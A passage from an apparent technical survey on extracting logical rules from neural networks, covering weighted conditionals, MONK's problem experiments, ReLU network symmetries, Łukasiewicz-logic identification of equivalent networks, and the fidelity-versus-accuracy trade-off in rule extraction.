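If each input is either true or false, sixteen assignments for P pass the second step, one for each combination of inputs. The eight in which P is 1 are preferred, and the one in which B and C are true but A is false is a counterexample to "typical P are A".

Rounding can change what the network computes. For example, the neuron R from the section on Boolean rules outputs the truncated identity of 2Q + E − 1.5. If A, C and D are true and B and E are false, Q outputs 0.8 and R outputs 0.1. With n = 10, rounding changes neither value. With n = 5, Q is still 0.8, but R's 0.1 is halfway between 0 and 0.2, and the rounding rule turns it into 0. A proof that uses few truth values therefore applies to a coarser network, which may differ from the trained one.

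### The robot experiments

Giordano and Theseider Dupré tested their program on two small networks for the MONK's problems, the artificial robot classification tasks that Leandro also used. Each network has one output and 17 true/false inputs that encode six attributes of a robot. The network for problem 1 has three hidden neurons, and the one for problem 3 has two.

In problem 1, a robot belongs to the class if its jacket is red or its head and body have the same shape. Problem 3 is the MONK-3 problem discussed earlier.

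| Problem | Statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Typical accepted robots have a red jacket or a matching head and body | Entailed for n = 1, 3, 5 and 9 |
| 1 | The same, but without the red jacket as an alternative | Not entailed for any of these n |
| 1 | The same, but without matching octagons as an alternative | Not entailed for any of these n |
| 1 | Robots typical of the first hidden neuron have a red jacket, or neither head nor body is round | Entailed for n = 1, 3, 5 and 9 |
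| 3 | Typical accepted robots satisfy the rule | Entailed for n = 1, 3, 5 and 9 |
| 3 | Typical rejected robots violate the rule | Not entailed for n = 1, entailed for n = 5 |

Checking the first statement took less than 10 seconds for every n. Alone, it is weak evidence that the network learned the rule, since a network that accepted only red jackets would also satisfy it. The failures in the next two rows matter because they mean that some typical accepted robots don't have red jackets, and that some qualify only through matching octagons.

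The result in the last row depends on what counts as "typical". The network for problem 3 wrongly rejects some robots. With n = 1, every rejected robot counts as fully rejected, so these mistakes are among the typical cases and refute the statement. With n = 5, a robot is fully rejected only if the output rounds to 0. The wrongly rejected robots presumably have somewhat higher outputs, so they are no longer typical and the statement holds. An engineer who read only the result for n = 5 could miss these errors.

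(The published rule for problem 3 also seems to contain a slip. Its first alternative is a red jacket and a sword, but the data set's documentation specifies the third jacket colour, which is green in the order that Giordano and Theseider Dupré themselves list.)

There are only 432 possible robots, so one could have run each network on all of them and checked the same statements without rounding. The experiments show that the method works on a trained network, but not that it is better than testing every input. It would be more useful when there are too many inputs to list.

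### How hard entailment is

Alviano, Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2023), in *Complexity and scalability of defeasible reasoning in many-valued weighted knowledge bases*, determined the problem's exact complexity, showing that it is complete for the class P^NP[log]. A program can solve any problem in this class in polynomial time if it can also call a solver for NP problems a number of times that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size.

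To find the typical cases, the program runs a binary search for the highest degree that any input gives the neuron. It first checks whether any input gives a degree of at least 0.5, then at least 0.75 if one does or 0.25 if none does, and so on. With 1,000 possible degrees, this takes about ten checks. A final check determines whether any input with the highest degree violates the statement.

Alviano and colleagues show that a much easier method is unlikely to exist by translating a known hard problem into weighted conditionals. The problem is to decide whether the largest number of clauses that can be true together is even. In the translation, some neurons have a heavily weighted connection to themselves, which forces their degree to be 0 or 1. Others count the satisfied clauses and compute whether the count is even. The translation uses only weighted conditionals, so the difficulty comes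 from the network itself.

The earlier program could handle only small sets of conditionals. Alviano and colleagues wrote new versions and tested them on artificial examples with many more possible assignments. Their more recent paper, *A framework for Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (2025), applies weighted conditionals to the solutions of an answer set program instead of to the inputs of a network. For example, if a program has thousands of solutions that describe students and employees, the conditionals rank the solutions by how typical each is of a student or an employee. A user can then check a statement about the typical solutions without reading every solution.

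### Threshold connectives

A different way to keep the weights is to add an operator to the logic that works like a neuron with a step activation. Researchers in description logic call it a perceptron connective or "tooth". It lists concepts with their weights, and something belongs to the combined concept if the weights of the listed concepts it belongs to add up to at least a threshold. Neuron P becomes

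(A: 2, B: 1, C: 1, D: −1), threshold 2

*Query-driven PAC-Learning for Reasoning* (2019) defines the same kind of operator for ordinary logical formulas. With k formulas, each of weight 1, the operator is "and" if the threshold is k and "or" if the threshold is 1.

Without nesting, the operator can express only what a single threshold function can. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) reports that such a function can express 14 of the 16 Boolean functions of two inputs, all but exclusive or and its negation. Nesting removes this limit by allowing the listed items to be formulas themselves. For example, exclusive or ("exactly one of A and B") becomes (A: 1, B: 1, A ∧ B: −2) with threshold 1.

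The notation keeps every weight but gives only a yes or no answer, so it is qualitative, like a weighted-sum rule on true/false inputs. Q becomes (A: 23, B: 9, C: 12, D: −11) with threshold 17. This looks very different from P's line, but a reasoning program would infer that the two define the same concept.

*Logical Neural Networks* (2020) keeps both the weights and the graded output. It generalises the Łukasiewicz connectives by giving each input x a weight w of at least 0 and each connective a constant β. With f as the truncated identity, the connectives are:

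- Weighted "and": f(β − Σ w(1 − x))
- Weighted "or": f(1 − β + Σ wx)

If all the weights and β are 1, these are the usual ⊙ and ⊕. With β = 3, neuron P (written with ¬D in place of D and weights of 2, 1, 1 and 1) is both a weighted "and" and a weighted "or", since both formulas reduce to f(2A + B + C + ¬D − 2). Either formula keeps the weights exact, but "and" and "or" lose much of their usual meaning.

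### Networks as arguments

Quantitative argumentation graphs, which treat neurons as arguments, can hold the same numbers. In *From Weighted Conditionals of Multilayer Perceptrons to Gradual Argumentation and Back*, positive weights are strengths of support and negative weights are strengths of attack. A supports P with strength 2, B and C each support it with strength 1, and D attacks it with strength 1. The bias becomes an extra argument that is always fully accepted and attacks P with strength 1. Arguments that nothing supports or attacks, such as A, have a basic strength equal to the input value.

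The same three conditions apply, with an argument's acceptability replacing the degree of membership. Under φ-coherence, P's acceptability again equals its activation, for example 0.8 when A = B = 0.6 and C = D = 0.

Potyka found that neural networks, read in this way, give argumentation graphs stronger guarantees than existing methods designed for argumentation. He was less optimistic about the benefits for machine learning, writing that the graphs give some networks an intuitive meaning but that the networks are still hard to understand because they are so large and dense. He thought the connection was more useful for combining a small, hand-written argumentation graph with a trained network, or for learning the strengths in such a graph from data.

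SpArX, short for Sparse Argumentative Explanations, deals with the size by compressing the network before turning it into a graph. A simple form of compression is to merge similar neurons. Suppose P and Q are hidden neurons with the same weight to the output, and a program replaces them with one neuron that has their average weights and bias:

2.15A + 0.95B + 1.1C − 1.05D − 1.3

At A = B = 0.6 and C = D = 0, the merged neuron outputs 0.56, the average of 0.8 and 0.32. At A = 0.5 and B = 0.3, it outputs 0.06, but the average of P and Q is 0.15. Merging is exact when both neurons are on the same straight segment of their activation function, and can introduce errors otherwise. Merging halves the number of arguments in the graph for this layer, but the graph's strengths are now those of a different network.

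*ILLC* (2025) proposes compressing the network one layer at a time so that the result stays closer to the original structure. Other methods are also approximate, including one listed in the survey *Argumentation and Machine Learning* (2024) that represents image classifiers as quantitative argumentation graphs.

### Is this just the weight matrix in another notation?

As a description of the network, the conditionals only restate the weights. Anyone can copy the weights into conditionals or a graph and back again without any reasoning, and the list gets no shorter. P has four weights and a bias, so it gets five conditionals. If the network for robot problem 1 is fully connected, its 54 weights and four biases become 58 conditionals. The promoter network that Towell and Shavlik reduced to nine rules would need about 3,000 conditionals. Reading the conditionals one by one could also mislead,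 since "typical P are A" has the highest weight in P's list and is false.

The logic defines precisely what follows from the list. "Typical accepted robots have a red jacket or a matching head and body" is a short statement that depends on all the network's weights together. Likewise, A has the highest weight in both P and Q, but only the definition of typicality shows that typical Q are A and typical P are not always A.

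However, someone has to think of the statement first, because the ASP program can confirm or refute the rule for the robots but doesn't search for one. It therefore complements methods such as SUBSET, which propose rules but may get them wrong when they chain them through hidden layers. Many of these checks also don't need conditionals. Checking whether every accepted input satisfies a certain formula is ordinary verification, which can be done with any exact representation of the network.

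The conditionals have a clearer advantage for reasoning with the network and other knowledge together. Giordano and Theseider Dupré suggest combining the conditionals from a network with strict rules from an expert. The same program can handle both, because it rejects every assignment that breaks a strict rule. But a strict rule doesn't correct the network. If an expert adds "every P is A", the program excludes the input on which B and C are true and A is false, and then derives that typical P are A, even though the neuron still fires on that input.

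## What each kind of extraction preserves

Four Boolean rules reproduce all of P's true/false answers but contain none of its weights. A list of weighted conditionals contains all the weights, but computing P's output from it also requires the activation function. The table compares the seven main forms of extraction, using P as the example. Its third column shows whether one can tell from the result that A has more influence than B. The column on hidden neurons applies when P is part of a larger network, and shows whether the result still has a separate term for P.

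| Form | Signs of the weights | A's greater influence | True/false answers | Graded answers | Hidden neurons | Sizes of the weights | Length for P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean rules | yes | by calculation | 16 of 16 | no | kept until someone chains the rules | no | 4 rules, 9 literals |
| M-of-N rule | yes | yes, A counts twice | 16 of 16 | no | kept | rough proportions | 1 rule, 5 literals |
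| Confidence rule | yes | no | at most 13 of 16 | no | kept | average only | 1 rule, 4 literals, 1 number |
| Penalties | yes | yes | 12 of 16, the rest tied | does not apply | kept | yes | 5 formulas |
| Łukasiewicz formula | yes | by calculation | 16 of 16 | exact | lost by substitution | by calculation | 19 variable occurrences |
| Fuzzy if-then rule | yes | yes | 16 of 16 for a logistic P | exact for a logistic P | kept | yes, through the cut-offs | 1 rule, 4 conditions, 1 constant |
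| Weighted conditionals | yes | yes | 16 of 16 with the activation function | exact with the activation function | kept | yes | 5 conditionals |

The M-of-N rule weights A and B in the proportion 2 to 1. P happens to have the same proportion, but Q, which has the same rule, has a proportion of 2.3 to 0.9. Applying a cutoff to the confidence rule's value turns the rule into a count of four equally weighted literals, which matches P on at most 13 inputs. Boolean rules contain no connection strengths, but they determine the Chow parameters, which show that A has greater influence.

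The Łukasiewicz formula doesn't contain the weights as numbers either, but comparing its values at nearby inputs reveals them. The bias then follows from any output strictly between 0 and 1. At A = 0.5, B = 0.3 and C = D = 0, for example, the output is 0.3, so the bias is 0.3 − 2 × 0.5 − 0.3 = −1. Zhang and Bölcskei show that this works for every neuron that uses the truncated identity and has an output that varies, because two linear expressions that agree on even a small region agree everywhere. So for a single neuron of this kind, any extraction that preserves the function also preserves the weights, but this is not true of a network with hidden neurons.

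### One function, many networks

Swapping two hidden neurons in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of weights but not the function. A layer of five neurons has 120 possible orders. With ReLU neurons, the function also stays the same if a neuron's bias and incoming weights are multiplied by a positive number and its outgoing weights are divided by that number. If P had a ReLU activation and an outgoing weight of 3, it would contribute 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 at A = B = 0.6 and C = D = 0. Doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weight would give the same contribution, 1.5 × 1.6 = 2.4. The truncated identity doesn't allow this rescaling, because the neuron would output 1 instead of 1.6.

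Mathematicians call such changes symmetries of the network. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, classifies them for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Apart from obvious symmetries such as reordering and rescaling, there is only one kind, which comes from the identity ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. Two networks with inputs x and y illustrate it:

- ReLU(x + y − 2) + ReLU(−x − 1) + ReLU(−y − 1) − 6
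- ReLU(−x − y + 2) + ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(y + 1) − 10

The two networks give the same output for every input, including −6 at x = y = 0 and −4 at x = y = 2, yet every incoming weight has the opposite sign in the second network. Reversing one neuron changes the output by a linear expression. Here the three expressions add up to a constant, which the output bias absorbs. Such a cancellation is exceptional. Ramakrishnan proves that any network of this kind can be changed by an arbitrarily small amount to give one whose only symmetries are reordering and rescaling.

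In the example, a rule for the first hidden neuron would count x and y in favour of its conclusion in one network and against it in the other, and both rules would be correct. The signs in a hidden neuron's rule can therefore describe a particular network without describing the function it computes.

In deeper networks, symmetries can involve several layers at once. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) describes all equivalent sets of weights for three-layer networks with a bottleneck (a narrow layer), provided the weights have no special coincidences. It also explains how part of the first layer can be undetectable from the network's output. A first-layer neuron switches on along a boundary in the input space, and the output normally bends there. But if every second-layer neuron is off along the whole boundary, the bend doesn't reach the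 output, so another network may have the boundary elsewhere and still compute the same function.

Gegenfurtner and colleagues also construct networks in which every pair of neighbouring layers, taken alone, allows only reordering and rescaling, although the whole network allows more. Examining a network layer by layer can therefore miss some of its symmetries. They write that no general description of the equivalent weights is known for networks with more than one hidden layer.

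### Equivalent networks have equivalent formulas

Zhang and Bölcskei's identification theorem covers ReLU networks of any depth, but it describes equivalence through formulas instead of listing the equivalent weights. In its basic version, the networks have integer weights and biases, and their inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1. They must also be non-degenerate, which means that:

- every hidden neuron is active for some input;
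- every hidden neuron is inactive for some input;
- no two neurons in a layer compute the same function of that layer's inputs;
- every hidden neuron has at least one outgoing weight that isn't zero.

A network that breaks one of these conditions has unnecessary parts. For example, one can delete a neuron that is never active or merge two identical neurons.

The theorem states that two such networks compute the same function if and only if a finite number of steps, each applying an axiom of Łukasiewicz logic, turns the formula extracted from one network into the formula extracted from the other. The axioms include x ⊕ y = y ⊕ x, x ⊕ ¬x = 1 and a less familiar one:

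(x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ y = (y ⊙ ¬x) ⊕ x

Both sides of the axiom above equal the larger of x and y. Two different networks compute this maximum, one as ReLU(x − y) + y and the other as ReLU(y − x) + x. At x = 0.3 and y = 0.7, the first adds 0 and 0.7, and the second adds 0.4 and 0.3. The extraction algorithm gives y ⊕ (x ⊙ ¬y) for the first network and x ⊕ ¬(¬y ⊕ x) for the second. Five steps turn one formula into the other, and the decisive step applies the axiom.

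**The proof idea.** Zhang and Bölcskei model the proof on Claude Shannon's analysis of switching circuits, in which two circuits are equivalent exactly when the laws of Boolean algebra turn one circuit's formula into the other's. For Boolean formulas this is easy to prove, because one can rewrite each formula as a list of the input combinations that make it true. Graded inputs have infinitely many combinations, so no such list exists. The proof instead has two steps:

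1. The extraction algorithm is exact, so if two networks compute the same function, their formulas do too.
2. By Chang's completeness theorem, an older result about Łukasiewicz logic, the axioms are enough to derive any two formulas with the same truth function from each other.

The intermediate formulas need not correspond to networks. In the example, the axiom applies to the formula for the maximum as a whole, so the derivation has to put this formula into a single node. But no single neuron computes the maximum, because a neuron's output has the same slope wherever it isn't flat, while the maximum rises with x on one side of the line x = y and with y on the other. Zhang and Bölcskei therefore define the equivalence of networks through their formulas. With this definition, the theorem follows quickly from Chang's. It guarantees that a derivation exists but sets no limit on its length. For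 the narrower family they studied, Gegenfurtner and colleagues give a polynomial-time test of whether two networks compute the same function.

**Keeping the network.** A further step leads from formulas back to networks, and here the usual way of writing the formula is not enough. These two networks both compute max(0, 6x − 5) for x between 0 and 1:

- ReLU(ReLU(4x − 3) + ReLU(2x − 1) − 1)
- ReLU(3 ReLU(2x − 1) − 2)

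The first network has two neurons in its first hidden layer, and the second has one. At x = 0.9, the first gives 0.6 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.4, and the second gives 3 × 0.8 − 2 = 0.4. Substituting each layer's formulas into the next turns both networks into six copies of x joined by ⊙, with the brackets in different places. Brackets make no difference to ⊙, so the resulting formula doesn't preserve the architecture.

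Zhang and Bölcskei avoid this by stopping before the substitution. They keep a graph with one formula per node, called a substitution graph, from which a construction algorithm can rebuild a non-degenerate network exactly, with every weight and bias. The table's entry "lost by substitution" therefore applies to the single long formula but not to the graph.

The theorem also holds for fractional and real weights, with extra axioms for the operators that divide or multiply degrees of truth. The real version covers any finite range of inputs, once the inputs and outputs are rescaled.

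Vlačić and Bölcskei had already solved the same problem for networks with tanh activations. The only symmetries of these networks act within a single layer. One can reorder the layer's neurons or, because tanh(s) = −tanh(−s), reverse the signs of a neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights. Tanh networks without redundant parts can therefore compute the same function only if they have the same number of hidden layers. ReLU networks can compute the same function with different numbers of hidden layers. For example, ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)), with two hidden layers, and ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), with one, both compute the truncated identity of x. A function thus determines the hidden neurons of a tanh network much more closely than those of a ReLU network.

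Zhang and Bölcskei also consider coarser inputs, which can take only evenly spaced values. If the only values are 0 and 1, the axioms become those of Boolean logic, and P's formula is equivalent to the fuzzy reading of its four Boolean rules. The rules preserve P's function only at this spacing and fail at any finer one. For example, if 0.5 is also allowed, P outputs 0 at A = 0.5 and B = C = D = 0, but the fuzzy reading gives 0.5.

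### When a network encodes a set of formulas

To compare a network with formulas that a person has written, one first has to decide what the network's states stand for. Odense and d'Avila Garcez make this decision part of their definition of semantic encoding. Their test has four steps:

1. Map each state of the network to the truth assignments it represents. In the usual mapping, each visible neuron stands for one proposition, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
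2. Run the network from every starting state and collect the states in which it settles or to which it keeps returning.
3. Combine the truth assignments that these states represent. If each state determines the truth of every proposition, one simply puts all the assignments together.
4. Compare the result with the models of the formulas, which are the assignments that make all of them true.

The network is a neural model of the formulas if there is at least one collected assignment and every collected assignment is a model of the formulas. It is a semantic encoding if the collected assignments also have exactly the same logical consequences as the formulas. A network that reaches every model and no other assignment is always a semantic encoding.

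Odense and d'Avila Garcez give an example with two neurons, A and B. Each has a bias of 2, a connection of −1 to itself and a connection of −1.5 to the other. Both update at the same time, and each turns on if its sum is at least 0. When both are off, each sum is 2, so both switch on. When both are on, each sum is 2 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so both switch off. When only one is on, its sum is 1 and the other's is 0.5, so both are on in the next step. From any start, the network ends up alternating between "both true" and "both false". These are the two models of A ↔ B, so the network is a semantic encoding of that formula.

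The same network fails the test for A ∨ ¬B. It is a neural model of this formula because it visits only models of the formula. But it never keeps the formula's third model, with A true and B false. Someone who reasoned from the network's states would conclude that A and B always have the same truth value, which doesn't follow from A ∨ ¬B. The network isn't a neural model of A ∧ B, because it repeatedly returns to the state where both are false.

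P's four Boolean rules also fail when read as plain implications. With the inputs held fixed, P has sixteen final states, each of which assigns a truth value to A, B, C, D and the output. The rules have 24 models, because they exclude only the eight assignments in which a condition holds and the output is false, and so allow the output to be true when no condition holds. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" leaves exactly sixteen models, and P passes. Q also passes if the mapping counts any output above 0 as true, so two networks with different weights can encode the same formula.

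How strict the test is depends on the mapping in its first step. If any mapping were allowed, a network with a single stable state would encode any set of formulas, because one could declare that this state represents all their models. Odense and d'Avila Garcez compare this with the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that every physical system implements every automaton under a suitable mapping. They therefore expect the mapping to preserve some structure, but they set no general rule because the right structure depends on the logic. Requiring one neuron per proposition is a strong restriction. A more flexible option is to let a pattern across several neurons represent a proposition.

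### Does an exact formula explain a network?

An exact formula leaves no gap between the rules and the network, which makes it tempting to regard the formula as an explanation. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The formula gives the same output as the network for every input.
2. A person can take in the whole formula.
3. The person knows what its atoms, the basic propositions, stand for.
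4. Anyone who understands such a formula understands why the network gives its outputs.

If all four premises are true, the formula explains the network. The extraction algorithm guarantees that the first premise is true for ReLU networks whose inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on what one wants to explain. The formula, six copies of x joined by ⊙, explains why an input of 0.8 gives an output of 0 and an input of 0.9 gives 0.4. It doesn't explain how the network arrives at these outputs, since two different architectures share the formula. An engineer can predict the network's behaviour without knowing the architecture, but needs it to change a hidden neuron.

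**Length.** P's formula, with 19 variable occurrences, is already hard to take in, and Q's formulas are far too long to write down. A defender can reply that extracted formulas are often longer than necessary. Zhang and Bölcskei give the example

(x ⊙ y) ⊕ ((¬x ⊙ y) ⊙ (x ⊙ ¬y))

The second half contains both x and ¬x, and x ⊙ ¬x is always 0, so the formula reduces to x ⊙ y. In the network, this corresponds to removing a branch that never affects the output. Chang's theorem guarantees that any shorter equivalent formula can be derived from the axioms, but a short one may not exist, and the theorem doesn't provide a fast way to find it.

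A substitution graph also keeps formulas short, because it doesn't copy a formula every time a later layer uses it. In the earlier example, where P feeds a second neuron as x, the second neuron's formula keeps its five variable occurrences instead of growing to 59. But the graph of a large network still has at least as many nodes as the network has neurons.

The shorter formula also contains the atom x, which stands for a hidden neuron. Unless readers know what x means, such as "the pressure is dangerous", they can calculate with the formula but can't relate it to anything outside the network. Odense and d'Avila Garcez note that hidden neurons often increase a network's computational power without representing relevant symbolic information, so their framework interprets only the visible neurons. Substitution removes the hidden atoms but makes the formula long again. Even then, the remaining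 atoms are readable only if the inputs are, and a single pixel of an image means little by itself.

Bede and colleagues found that two fuzzy rules are sufficient for any bounded network. These rules are exact and very short, but their categories are just the network's output in another form. The rules meet the first two premises but fail the third, so exactness and brevity together are not enough.

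KBANN gives hidden neurons meanings from the start. It is also possible to name a neuron afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it, but the name can be wrong even when the formula is exact. If someone labels x "dangerous pressure" and the neuron also responds to low temperature, the formula still gives correct outputs, but the explanation is wrong. Because of the symmetries of ReLU networks, another network that computes the same function may also have no neuron to which the name applies.

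A more modest defence is to drop the second premise and use the formula for verification, as Preto and Finger suggest. A statement proven with the formula may be short, and its terms may all refer to inputs that people understand. The exact formula is then used to find and check explanations, and a person only has to understand the results. This seems to be the strongest case for exact formulas of large networks.

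### Should rules copy a network's mistakes?

Readable rules extracted from a large network usually give different answers from it on some inputs. Where the network is wrong, the rules can match either its answer or the correct one, which Zhou described as the dilemma between fidelity and accuracy. Whether a difference counts as a fault depends on what the rules are for.

With two classes, every disagreement between the rules and the network either corrects a mistake by the network or introduces a new one, so

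accuracy of the rules = accuracy of the network + share corrected − share spoiled

Suppose a network is right on 90% of cases, and the rules extracted from it correct its errors on 4% of cases but introduce errors on another 1%. The rules are then right on 93% of cases and agree with the network on 95%, which is their fidelity. Making them copy the network on the corrected 4% would raise their fidelity to 99% but lower their accuracy to 89%. Making them copy it on the other 1% would raise both. Fidelity and accuracy conflict only on cases the network gets wrong, so the dilemma matters little for a network that is almost always right.

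An algorithm that Zhou and his colleagues had published gave rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy under one setting and the reverse under another, and nobody had said which was better. This led Zhou to separate rule extraction *using* neural networks, which looks for accurate rules about the world, from rule extraction *for* neural networks, which shows how a trained network works. He considers the search for accurate rules the main aim, because people choose a network when it is more accurate than other methods. When the aim is to understand the network, he regards rules that are more accurate than the network as undesirable. He keeps consistency and comprehensibility as criteria for both.

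By this standard, the DNA rules that equalled or outperformed Towell and Shavlik's networks succeed as a theory of DNA, but they describe the networks incorrectly wherever they correct the networks' mistakes.

Neuron P shows why someone might want rules that copy a mistake. Suppose again that P is wrong on only one input. It outputs 0 when A and D are true and B and C are false, but the correct answer is "true". The two rules "if A" and "if B ∧ C ∧ ¬D" are then correct on all sixteen inputs and agree with P on fifteen. P's own four rules agree with it on all sixteen and are correct on fifteen. Someone deciding actual cases should use the two correct rules, but an engineer repairing P needs the four faithful ones, because they show that P wrongly requires B, C or ¬D in addition to A.
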